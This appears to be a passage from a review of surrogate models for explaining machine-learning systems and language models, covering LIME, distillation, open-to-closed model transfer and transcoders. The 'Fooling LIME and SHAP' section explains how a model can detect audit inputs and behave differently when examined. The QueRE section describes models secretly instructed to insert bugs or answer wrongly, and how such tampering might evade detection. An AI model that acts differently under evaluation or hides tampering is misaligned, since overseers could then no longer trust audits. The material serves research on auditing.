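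Recent work still uses these methods. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees to 100,000 recorded decisions by a group of communicating agents. Each agent's tree had at most 15 questions in a row but about 1,800 decision points in total, too many for anyone to read as a whole. A person can still learn from summaries, such as that 18% of the questions concern the distance to the nearest target. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead cuts a large tree down step by step and measures the reward after each cut, so users can see how much each simplification lowers the reward.

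*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent into a tree with DAgger, then uses a language model to explain the agent's behaviour from the tree. This adds a second source of error, since the language model could describe the tree correctly even when the tree does not match the agent's behaviour.

### When the data change

A surrogate can pass the fourth step and still fail later if the test's unseen inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close brackets in strings such as "([ ]{ })", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

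Friedman and colleagues then simplified the part of the network that looks back for this bracket by compressing the numbers it uses for the search to as few as four dimensions. On new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified model would have expected the network to fail on strings it could handle.

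A different simplification would have led to the opposite error, making the network look more capable than it was. It put all the network's attention on a single earlier bracket instead of spreading it over several. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original network was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues think the compressed versions kept only coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Those features were enough for familiar strings but not for unfamiliar ones. Fitting the simplification to unfamiliar strings as well might help, but researchers can only include the kinds of data they have thought of.

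They found a similar gap in models that predicted the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and the simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying one component cut agreement on such names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code.

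These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, leaving most of the original network in place. But the gap could well be larger for a surrogate fitted only to a target's outputs, because it keeps none of the target's network.

### Classifiers built to fool the surrogate

The targets discussed so far were not built to help or hinder the people studying them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to use a racist classifier and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME. They also considered SHAP, a related method that fits local linear models with weights taken from game theory.

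Both methods run the target on altered inputs, and altered inputs tend to look odd. LIME's version for tables adds random noise to every value, so it might ask about a defendant with 2.4 previous arrests. The company can train a detector on real and altered records, and then deploy

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

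where $f$ is the racist classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people get the decisions of $f$, while LIME mostly fits its surrogate to $\psi$.

Slack and colleagues tried this with the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Their $f$ predicted reoffending from race alone, and their $\psi$ used a meaningless feature they had added to the data. For one defendant, LIME's weight on race was −0.42 when applied to $f$ and exactly zero when applied to $e$. The meaningless feature came first in LIME's explanations of $e$ for every defendant in the test set. The attack was less effective against SHAP, but it still removed race from first place in 84% of cases. On the real test records, $e$ made the same decisions as $f$ every time in the LIME experiment and 91% of the time in the SHAP experiment.

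The attack depends on the detector, and LIME still identified race when the detector was poor. Classifiers designed to fool LIME also didn't fool SHAP. Safety tests of language models have the same weakness when the model can tell a test from ordinary use. So does the kidney study in principle, though nothing suggests that its models were deceptive. Drawing each patient's features independently made the estimate of $\varepsilon$ convincing, but it also produces combinations that real patients seldom have, and a model built to deceive could look for them.

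One precaution is to carry out the fourth step on real inputs. A surrogate fitted to $\psi$ would poorly predict how $e$ treats real defendants, so an auditor who compared its predictions with $e$'s decisions would see that something was wrong. Researchers are still working on more resistant versions of the methods, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

### Rudin's objection and some replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects even to surrogates built in good faith. She argues that if a surrogate matched its target perfectly, we could use it and discard the target, so a surrogate that we need alongside its target must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the target 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a judge or doctor who can't tell which tenth has no good reason to trust any of them.

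Her second argument is that a surrogate may be right about the target's outputs and wrong about the reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused the program of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear. If so, a linear model can't fully account for the effects of age and criminal history on the scores. Because both are correlated with race, the model may attribute some of their influence to race, which COMPAS may not use at all. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when existing language models are used as surrogates. They often give the same answer as the target, but for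 different reasons.

The second argument seems stronger than the first. A surrogate that is wrong one time in ten can still be useful, as a weather forecast with that record is, provided nobody treats a single explanation as proof. But more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped ProPublica, because the features were correlated in the records. Han and colleagues avoided much of this problem by inventing their patients, which requires being able to run the target on any input.

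Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. This seems right for predicting reoffending, since she reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS. The advice is hard to follow for language models, because nobody knows how to build a readable model that can do what they do. She also suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations", which is easier to adopt.

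Another reply is to claim less. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest width $w$ such that an explanation of input $x$ stays above a chosen level of fidelity throughout the box

$$\{z : |z_i - x_i| \le w \text{ for every feature } i\}$$

A user then knows how far from $x$ the explanation applies. In the "not bad" example, the region would have to exclude the empty review. The guarantee holds only with high probability, since the method can't query the target at every point. A classifier like Slack and colleagues' might still pass if real records are rare inside the box.

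*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar discipline to interpretability research in general. It treats each method as a surrogate paired with a question about the target and a measure of error. On this view, calling a surrogate faithful means little without saying which question it answers.

### Surrogates as hypotheses

A researcher can also treat a surrogate as a hypothesis about how the target works, which later experiments might refute. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with language models playing rock-paper-scissors. Each model played 300-round games against 15 simple programs whose patterns it could learn to exploit, making about 90,000 choices in total. The team compared these with the choices 411 people had made against the same programs.

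The surrogates were short computer programs that predict a player's next move from the game so far. A search tool called AlphaEvolve had a language model write and repeatedly revise these programs. It scored each one on how much probability it gave to moves it hadn't been fitted to and how easy its code would be for a person to understand. The winning programs predicted the players' moves better than a standard model from behavioural game theory did.

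The simple programs that best imitate people and Gemini 2.5 Pro both learn how valuable each move has been and keep a model of the opponent. The program for Gemini has a more detailed model of the opponent and also updates the value of moves that Gemini didn't play. This could explain why the strongest language models won more often than people.

Wang and colleagues warn that the programs may not match the real causes of the behaviour, because the search selects only for prediction and simplicity. But the programs are specific enough to test. For example, if Gemini learns from moves it didn't play, changing what those moves would have earned should change what it does next.

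### Predicting errors from follow-up questions

If all we need is a warning when a language model is probably wrong, we don't have to imitate its decisions at all. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let a model answer a question and then ask it about 50 more, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?". For each follow-up $q_j$ they record

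$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

which is the probability that the model says yes, given the original question $x$ and its answer $a$. A linear model then learns from labelled examples which pattern of probabilities goes with correct answers. Sam and colleagues call the method QueRE.

The predictor's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a predictor that expects every answer to be right. The table compares QueRE with the model's own confidence after answering and with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times.

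| Task | Target | Own confidence | Semantic entropy | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| School maths | GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Programming contests | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Programming contests | GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Asking the models directly whether they were right was about as good as guessing, but the 50 answers together were informative. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models have insight into their own mistakes, because the linear model doesn't need the answers to be true. If a target answers that it is free from bias slightly more often when it has made an error, that is as useful for prediction as an honest admission. Sam and colleagues say they treat the answers as abstract inputs, not as explanations.

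The patterns also carry over to new data and other models better than one might expect. For Llama 3 70B, a predictor trained on one set of factual questions scored 0.90 on another set. A predictor trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.83 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

QueRE can only be used after the target has answered, though, and it predicts only whether the answer is right. A surrogate can predict the answer itself before the target gives it.

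Sam and colleagues also used the follow-up answers to detect tampering. They gave some copies of GPT-4o mini hidden instructions to put bugs in the code they wrote, and a linear model distinguished these copies from normal ones with 100% accuracy. The accuracy was 93% for copies instructed to answer yes/no questions wrongly. But the linear model had learned from labelled examples of both tampered and normal copies. Someone who suspects an unknown kind of tampering would have no tampered examples to train on, and a copy instructed to hide the tampering might answer the follow-up questions differently.

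## Using an open model to explain a closed one

To study a language model's internals, researchers need its weights and activations, but the companies behind many widely used models keep both private. Outsiders can only send text to such a closed model and read its reply, and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely next words. Many researchers therefore study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope their findings also hold for the closed one. The open model then serves as a surrogate, although nobody has trained it to imitate the target.

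Some findings about open models probably carry over to closed ones. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that some circuits (groups of components that work together on a task) appear in many models, while many others are specific to one model or task. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that models of different sizes use similar algorithms, though with different components. Neither result shows whether a particular open model is a good guide to a particular closed one. In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues at Meta proposed a way to measure this.

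### One exact number from inside a closed model

Suppose a model has to answer a question with "true" or "false". It gives every word $t$ in its vocabulary a score, $z \cdot u_t$, where $z$ is the list of numbers the network has computed by its last layer and $u_t$ is a fixed list for that word. The log-probability of the word is then

$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C$$

where $C$ depends on the scores of all the words in the vocabulary. An outsider who sees only a few probabilities can't work out $C$, so the scores stay hidden. But $C$ is the same for every word, and it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

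$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

This difference, $\ell$, is the *log-odds*. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.80 and "false" 0.10, the log-odds are $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Positive values favour "true" and negative values favour "false". The log-odds also show how far the model's internal state lies along $v$, the direction that separates the two answers. An outsider can therefore learn one exact fact about the state from two reported numbers. (In practice, Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", which makes this second reading approximate.)

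To find out what an answer depends on, they delete one sentence $i$ from the prompt $x$ and run the model again. The sentence's attribution is the resulting change:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus i)$$

They then compare a surrogate $S$ with a target $T$ in four ways:

- *Prediction fidelity* is $r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T)$, the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds on the same prompts.
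- *Attribution fidelity* is $r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$, the squared correlation between their attributions for the same deletions.
- *Mechanistic fidelity* is the squared correlation between quantities measured inside both models, such as how much attention each pays to a sentence.
- *Cross-level fidelity* is the squared correlation between a quantity measured inside the surrogate and the target's attributions.

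A squared correlation runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line rule could predict from the other's. Differences in scale don't affect it, which is useful because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama stay below 10. Unlike mechanistic fidelity, which requires access to the internals of both models, cross-level fidelity requires access only to the surrogate's. It can therefore test whether something found inside an open model is informative about a closed one.

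### Same answers, different sentences

Here is an invented case in which prediction fidelity is perfect and attribution fidelity is zero. Two models read a passage about a bridge and answer whether it is more than a century old. Both say "true", with log-odds of 4. They then read a passage about a lake and answer whether it is safe to swim in. Both say "false", with log-odds of −4. When somebody deletes one sentence at a time, the log-odds change as follows:

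| Deleted sentence | Attribution in the surrogate | Attribution in the target |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1894." | 4 | 0 |
| "Queen Victoria cut the ribbon." | 0 | 4 |
| "The water is full of toxic algae." | −4 | 0 |
| "The council has banned swimming." | 0 | −4 |

The surrogate's answers depend on the date and the algae, while the target's depend on the queen and the ban. The correlation between the two columns of attributions is zero. Someone who studied the surrogate would correctly predict both of the target's answers but get every reason wrong. The mistake would matter once the inputs changed. If an editor altered the date to 1994 and left the queen in, the surrogate would change its answer and the target would not.

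### Results for eleven models

Chlenski and colleagues tested 11 models (four Qwens, four Llamas, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), which make 55 pairs. They ran five of the open models themselves and used the other six through APIs. Their main benchmark was BoolQ, which consists of 3,270 true/false questions about short passages. They deleted each sentence in turn, including those in the instructions, which gave 27,516 deletions per model. The other benchmarks were WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fits a blank), ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (school reading comprehension).

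| Benchmark | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, first round | 0.531 | 0.308 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

The ANLI and RACE figures come from a related measure for questions with more than two answers, so only the order within those rows can be compared with the other rows. On BoolQ, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in every pair. When the surrogate was one of the five models the team ran and the target was one of the six accessed through an interface, the medians were slightly lower, at 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution.

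Random variation between runs explains very little of the shortfall. The team ran every model five more times and calculated that, if noise were the only limit, attribution fidelity could have reached at least 0.913 for every pair. Some of the 0.451 reflects agreement that doesn't depend on reading the passage in the same way. Deleting the question weakens almost any answer, so two models will agree about that deletion even if they read the passage differently. When the team shuffled one model's attributions among deletions of the same kind, matched on both models' answers, a fidelity of 0.175 remained. For passage sentences alone, fidelity was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the 0.404 is the cleaner estimate of how far the models use the same evidence.

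Agreement was lower still when the team rewrote the instructions instead of deleting a sentence. They gave all eleven models ten alternative sets of instructions for 400 ANLI questions and measured how the log-odds changed. The squared correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.092. It was 0.095 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though their log-odds matched at 0.84 under the same instructions.

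### Attention patterns and internal changes

Two models can attend to the same sentences and still use them differently. Attention weights control how much a network draws on each earlier word, and researchers often treat them as a sign of which words matter to a model's output. The five open models had very similar attention patterns, with median agreement between 0.86 and 0.90 depending on how the team combined the weights. Yet for the median pair on BoolQ, a surrogate's attention explained 0.3% or less of the variation in the other model's attributions, and it explained no more than about 6% for any pair.

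This comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage, because attention weights are never negative, whereas an attribution can push towards either answer. If we ignore the direction of attributions and consider only their size, average attention explains about 20% of the variation, or 14% for passage sentences. That is some information, but not much given how well the models agree on attention.

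The team also looked for the disagreement inside the networks. If deleting a sentence changes the final internal state by $\Delta z$, the attribution is

$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

The length of $v$ is fixed for a given model and task, so an attribution depends on the size of the internal change and how closely it aligns with $v$. A small change along $v$ can reverse the answer, even though a large change at right angles to $v$ has no effect on it. The open models agreed closely on the size of the change (median 0.843) but not on its direction (median 0.201).

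Much of the agreement on size arises because deleting part of the instructions changes any model's state a great deal. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.599 on size and 0.137 on direction. On these sentences, the size of the change inside a surrogate still explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, about three times as much as attention did. Attributions can also agree to some extent when directions agree poorly, since the same pairs had an attribution fidelity of 0.394 on these sentences.

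In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the whole internal states of open models from eight families. Their similarity measure equals 1 when two networks arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. They place a model's "decision" at the first layer where a simple classifier can tell, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before the decision and 0.274 in the layers after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. But they infer this mainly from similarity and didn't try to transfer a circuit. When they applied one model's classifier to the internal states of other models, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. High similarity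 is also weak evidence, since untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

By contrast, Chlenski and colleagues found that attribution fidelity was low in the first half of the network and rose in the second, but they tracked only the direction that separates "true" from "false". For pairs of unrelated words, agreement between models fell with depth. The late layers may therefore become more alike in how they represent the answer and less alike in most other respects.

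### Why the gap partly disappears

The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models agree less on reasons than on answers. Part of this gap comes from mixing questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false". Any two competent models will mostly have positive log-odds on the first group and negative log-odds on the second, so their log-odds will be strongly correlated even if their confidence is unrelated within each group. Mixing the groups doesn't raise the correlation between attributions in the same way, because each attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, which cancels whatever the correct answer adds to both.

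Chlenski and colleagues checked this by splitting the BoolQ questions:

| Questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly closes. Among those that both models answer correctly, it reverses, and prediction fidelity is higher in only three of the 55 pairs when the answer is "true" and two when it is "false". This last comparison somewhat exaggerates the reversal, because it keeps only questions on which both models' log-odds have the same sign, and narrowing a variable's range tends to lower its correlations.

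The pooled prediction score mostly measures whether two models choose the same answer, and is a poor measure of whether they are confident about the same questions. So these results don't show that models generally agree less on reasons than on predictions. But even on questions that both models answered correctly, one model's attributions explained only about half of the variation in the other's, so the models often used different evidence to reach the same answer.

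Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Ranking the 55 pairs by prediction fidelity gave almost the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Prediction fidelity can therefore identify the best available surrogate, though it can't show that the surrogate is good enough.

### Qwen as a stand-in for GPT-4o

An average over thousands of questions may hide a group on which the surrogate works well. The team looked for such a group with Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o in the study, by measuring how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. They call this its *support*:

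$$\text{support} = \max_i\ \Delta\ell_i \cdot \text{sign}(\ell)$$

Suppose Qwen answers "false" with log-odds of −5, and deleting one sentence moves them to −1. That sentence's attribution is −4, and multiplying it by the sign of the answer (−1 for "false") gives a support of 4. Calculating support requires only the open model, so a user can do it before sending anything to the closed one.

The test was whether the same sentence in the passage most influenced both Qwen and GPT-4o. It did on 82% of questions in the third where Qwen's support was highest, and on 47% of the rest. In that top third, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most content words with the question matched it 63% of the time. Using Qwen therefore gave about half of the possible improvement over matching words.

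The method also worked for other pairs. Qwen matched the six models accessed through interfaces 76–86% of the time on its favourable third and 43–53% on the rest, and Llama 3.1-8B was almost as good a surrogate. A typical pair of the six matched each other 78% of the time on Qwen's favourable third, so Qwen predicted one of them there about as well as another of the six would have.

A user might expect confidence to work as well as support, but it doesn't. These are medians over the six targets:

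| How the team ranked the questions | Same top sentence, top third | Same top sentence, the rest |
|---|---|---|
| By Qwen's support | 82% | 49% |
| By Qwen's confidence | 57% | 61% |
| By the target's confidence | 66% | 58% |

A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence, for example when several sentences say the same thing. It can also be confident that the answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something, and deleting sentences cannot reveal that. This limits the method, because the surrogate answered "true" to more than 80% of the questions in the favourable third. Among questions that Qwen answered "false", high support raised the match only from 44–52% to 53–68%.

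The surrogate was least helpful with the target's mistakes, which are often what a user most wants explained. When the target was wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models had the same top sentence 66–80% of the time on Qwen's favourable third of questions. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, the figure was 40–49%, no better than on the unfavourable questions. Comparing the two models' answers is therefore a useful check before trusting Qwen's explanation of the target's answer.

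### Higher scores in other studies

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, found much closer agreement. They removed sentences from the documents that Llama 3.1-70B had used to answer a question and measured how much less likely its reply became. When smaller Llamas scored the same reply, their attributions correlated with the large model's at 0.88 to 0.94 (0.77 to 0.88 when squared). Belonging to the same model family can't fully explain this agreement, because Llama 3.1-8B had a median attribution fidelity of only 0.450 with the larger Llamas on BoolQ. The task probably matters too. In this one, usually only a few sentences contain the answer and the rest are a distraction, and Qwen was a good guide to GPT-4o on questions of that kind.

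Cost is another reason to use a surrogate. One LIME explanation can take a thousand queries, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers costs over $100. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the explanations with small open models instead, and only for inputs on which the small model and GPT-4o gave the same answer. They tested how accurately each explanation predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs. Explanations from two Qwen models were over 90% as accurate as those made from GPT-4o itself. This test is more lenient than attribution fidelity, because always predicting the original answer scores well if most alterations don't change it.

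They also ran a more practical test, using the explanations to decide which worked examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts without losing much accuracy. On average across eight tasks, they could cut 46% of the examples at random, 55% using Qwen's explanations, and 60% using GPT-4o's own. Qwen's explanations therefore provided about two thirds of the improvement over random cutting that GPT-4o's did, which is a useful result for a cheap model.

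### Models that report no probabilities

Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't return log-probabilities. The closed models they could test were older, and even those returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely words. When a model gave "true" nearly all the probability, the value for "false" could be missing. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, about a quarter of the BoolQ deletions couldn't be compared for this reason, and these were the cases where a model was most confident.

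A closed model can also change without notice, so a surrogate may need to be checked again after a few months. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but these attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier.

All four benchmarks have a short list of possible answers. But people mostly use language models to write open-ended text, which has no single pair of words to compare. Deleting sentences shows which inputs matter but not how the network processes them, so high attribution fidelity wouldn't show that a circuit found in Qwen also exists in GPT-4o.

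*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME for models that return only text. It removes sentences from the prompt and scores each altered prompt by how much the model's output degrades. Researchers could use these scores to compare an open model with a closed one that reports no probabilities, and could also apply them to open-ended writing. Unlike log-odds, however, the scores would not correspond to a direction in the model's internal state.

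## Rebuilding a model's computation in readable parts

A language model's weights and activations are hard to interpret directly because a single number inside the model usually takes part in many unrelated computations. One way around this is to build and study a replacement model, which keeps some of the target's components and swaps the hardest ones to read for readable ones trained to do the same job. A formula or decision tree fitted to the target's outputs leaves out the steps between the input and the answer. A replacement model is meant to reproduce those steps too, so there is more reason to think it matches the target's computation, but this is much harder to check than whether the outputs agree.

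### Features that write to several layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, such as from "Dallas" to the last token of a question. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's list separately.

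MLP blocks are difficult to interpret because the things a person would recognise, such as a mention of Texas, usually correspond to directions in the activations, called *features*, rather than to single neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that one feature typically combines a great many neurons, each of which responds non-linearly. They approximated the MLP block with a *transcoder*, a much wider block in which only a few units are active at a time. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers of a small Llama model. A third of the way through training, fewer than 100 features were active on average.

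In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic let each feature contribute to several layers. Their *cross-layer transcoder* first reads features from $h_\ell$, the numbers that enter the MLP block at layer $\ell$:

$$z_\ell = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right)$$

Each entry of $z_\ell$ is the activation of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. The transcoder then reconstructs the output of the MLP block at layer $\ell'$ from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

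$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Every pair of layers has its own matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}$, so a Texas feature read at layer 5 can add one thing to layer 5's output and another to layer 9's. An ordinary transcoder builds each layer's output only from that layer's features, so similar features tend to recur across layers. Sharing features across layers makes the diagrams smaller.

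Training rewards the transcoder for closely matching the real output and penalises it for having many active features. It doesn't require the features to make sense to people. A person or, often, another language model then names each feature based on the text that activates it most strongly. The name may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to.

### Why an exact match is no evidence

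If researchers replace the MLP blocks and leave the rest of the network unchanged, they get the *full* replacement model. It runs by itself on any prompt, but small errors at each layer affect later layers, and the model often gives a different answer from the original.

To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for one prompt:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its activations.
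2. Fix the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the factors that the network uses to rescale its activations.
3. For each MLP block and each token, add an error term $\varepsilon = m - \hat m$, which is the real output minus the transcoder's.

Since $\hat m + \varepsilon = m$, the local model gives exactly the original's output on this prompt, no matter how good or bad the transcoder is. Suppose the MLP block adds 10 to some number. A good transcoder might add 9, which makes the error term 1. A useless transcoder that always adds 0 has an error term of 10, and its local model matches the original just as well.

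In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built local replacement models of an image generator and compared their results with the original's. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was between 0.985 and 1.000. The shortfall came from rounding, so the comparison tested the software rather than the explanation.

The error terms are also correct for only one prompt, so the local model can help explain an answer the target has already given but can't predict what the target will do on a different prompt.

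### From Dallas to Austin

The local model makes the arithmetic simple. With attention fixed, the active features affect one another linearly, and the contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of $s$. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how far the direction that $s$ writes overlaps with the direction that $t$ reads, after the fixed attention has moved the information between tokens. The contributions from features, input tokens and error terms add up to the total input of $t$, apart from a constant.

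An *attribution graph* shows each source as a node and each contribution as an arrow. Software builds the graph backwards from the answer, or from a feature of interest, then removes the nodes and arrows that matter least. In the image generator, this took about 40 minutes per graph on one high-end processor. The graphs typically started with thousands of nodes and had 300 to 500 after pruning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the attribution graph, a feature for Texas becomes active before the answer.

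As an invented example of how to read such a graph, suppose the feature favouring "Austin" receives 12 units of input: six from the Texas feature, three from a feature for being asked about a capital, one directly from "Dallas", and two from error terms. Half of the input then comes through the Texas feature, and a sixth has no readable explanation.

At this stage, the path through Texas is a hypothesis. Anthropic's researchers tested it by replacing the Texas feature inside the original model with a California feature. Claude then answered "Sacramento". If the model had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, without using the state in its later layers, the swap should not have produced California's capital.

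The swap doesn't rule out that there is also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, because a strong California signal might outweigh that link. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the question, but not why the model attended to that word, because the local model copies its attention patterns from the original model.

### How closely replacement models match their targets

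The published figures measure different things. The simplest measure is next-token agreement, the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original have the same most likely next token. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder reached 50% agreement on an 18-layer language model, according to the summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 97.3% to 98.7% agreement between the original and rebuilt versions of four Qwen-3 models, or two to four disagreements per model on 150 prompts. They were studying how agents extract facts about a user from a conversation, decide how to update their stored facts, and answer questions from them. The original and rebuilt models also gave similar probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, averaged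 less than 0.003 for every model size.

These replacement models may not be much better than Anthropic's. Every prompt stopped partway through a fixed template, and in one of the three tasks the model only had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. That is presumably easier to match than the next word of ordinary text. Mao and colleagues also don't say, when describing the test, whether the replacement models included error terms. Including them would make agreement almost automatic.

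Mazur and colleagues left out the error terms when they tested full replacement in FLUX.1, the image generator they studied. They replaced the MLP blocks in 16 of its 57 layers and compared the results with the original model's on 512 prompts, using the compressed form that the network produces before the final picture. The average cosine similarity was 0.78. The pictures kept their layout and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

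Other scores measure how much of an attribution graph consists of readable parts. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or the prompt's tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the answer. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the answer that, traced all the way back, starts at the prompt's tokens instead of an error term. It is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 5% of its input from error terms and every path has four steps, completeness is 0.95 but the replacement score is $0.95^4$, or about 0.81. Draye and colleagues report a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8.

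High scores mean that error terms play a small part in the graph, but the original model may still compute its answer differently. Error terms matter much more in some graphs than in others. In FLUX.1, features in the part of the network that handles text got 84% of their input from other features. Features in the part that handles the image got only 46% from other features and 30% from error terms.

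*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a related tool that breaks activations into features without modelling the computation between them. On several common evaluations, autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones. The paper concludes that researchers who claim to explain a network's computation need to change a feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

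The change has to happen in the original network, because the graph describes the local replacement model correctly by construction. For each of 86 graphs, Mazur and colleagues removed the 30 most influential features one at a time from the original image generator and compared the sizes of the effects on the other 29 with the graph's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. They cite an average of 0.72 from a similar test by Ameisen and colleagues on a language model. The graphs were better at identifying large effects than at ranking small ones. All 86 came from the team's own case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

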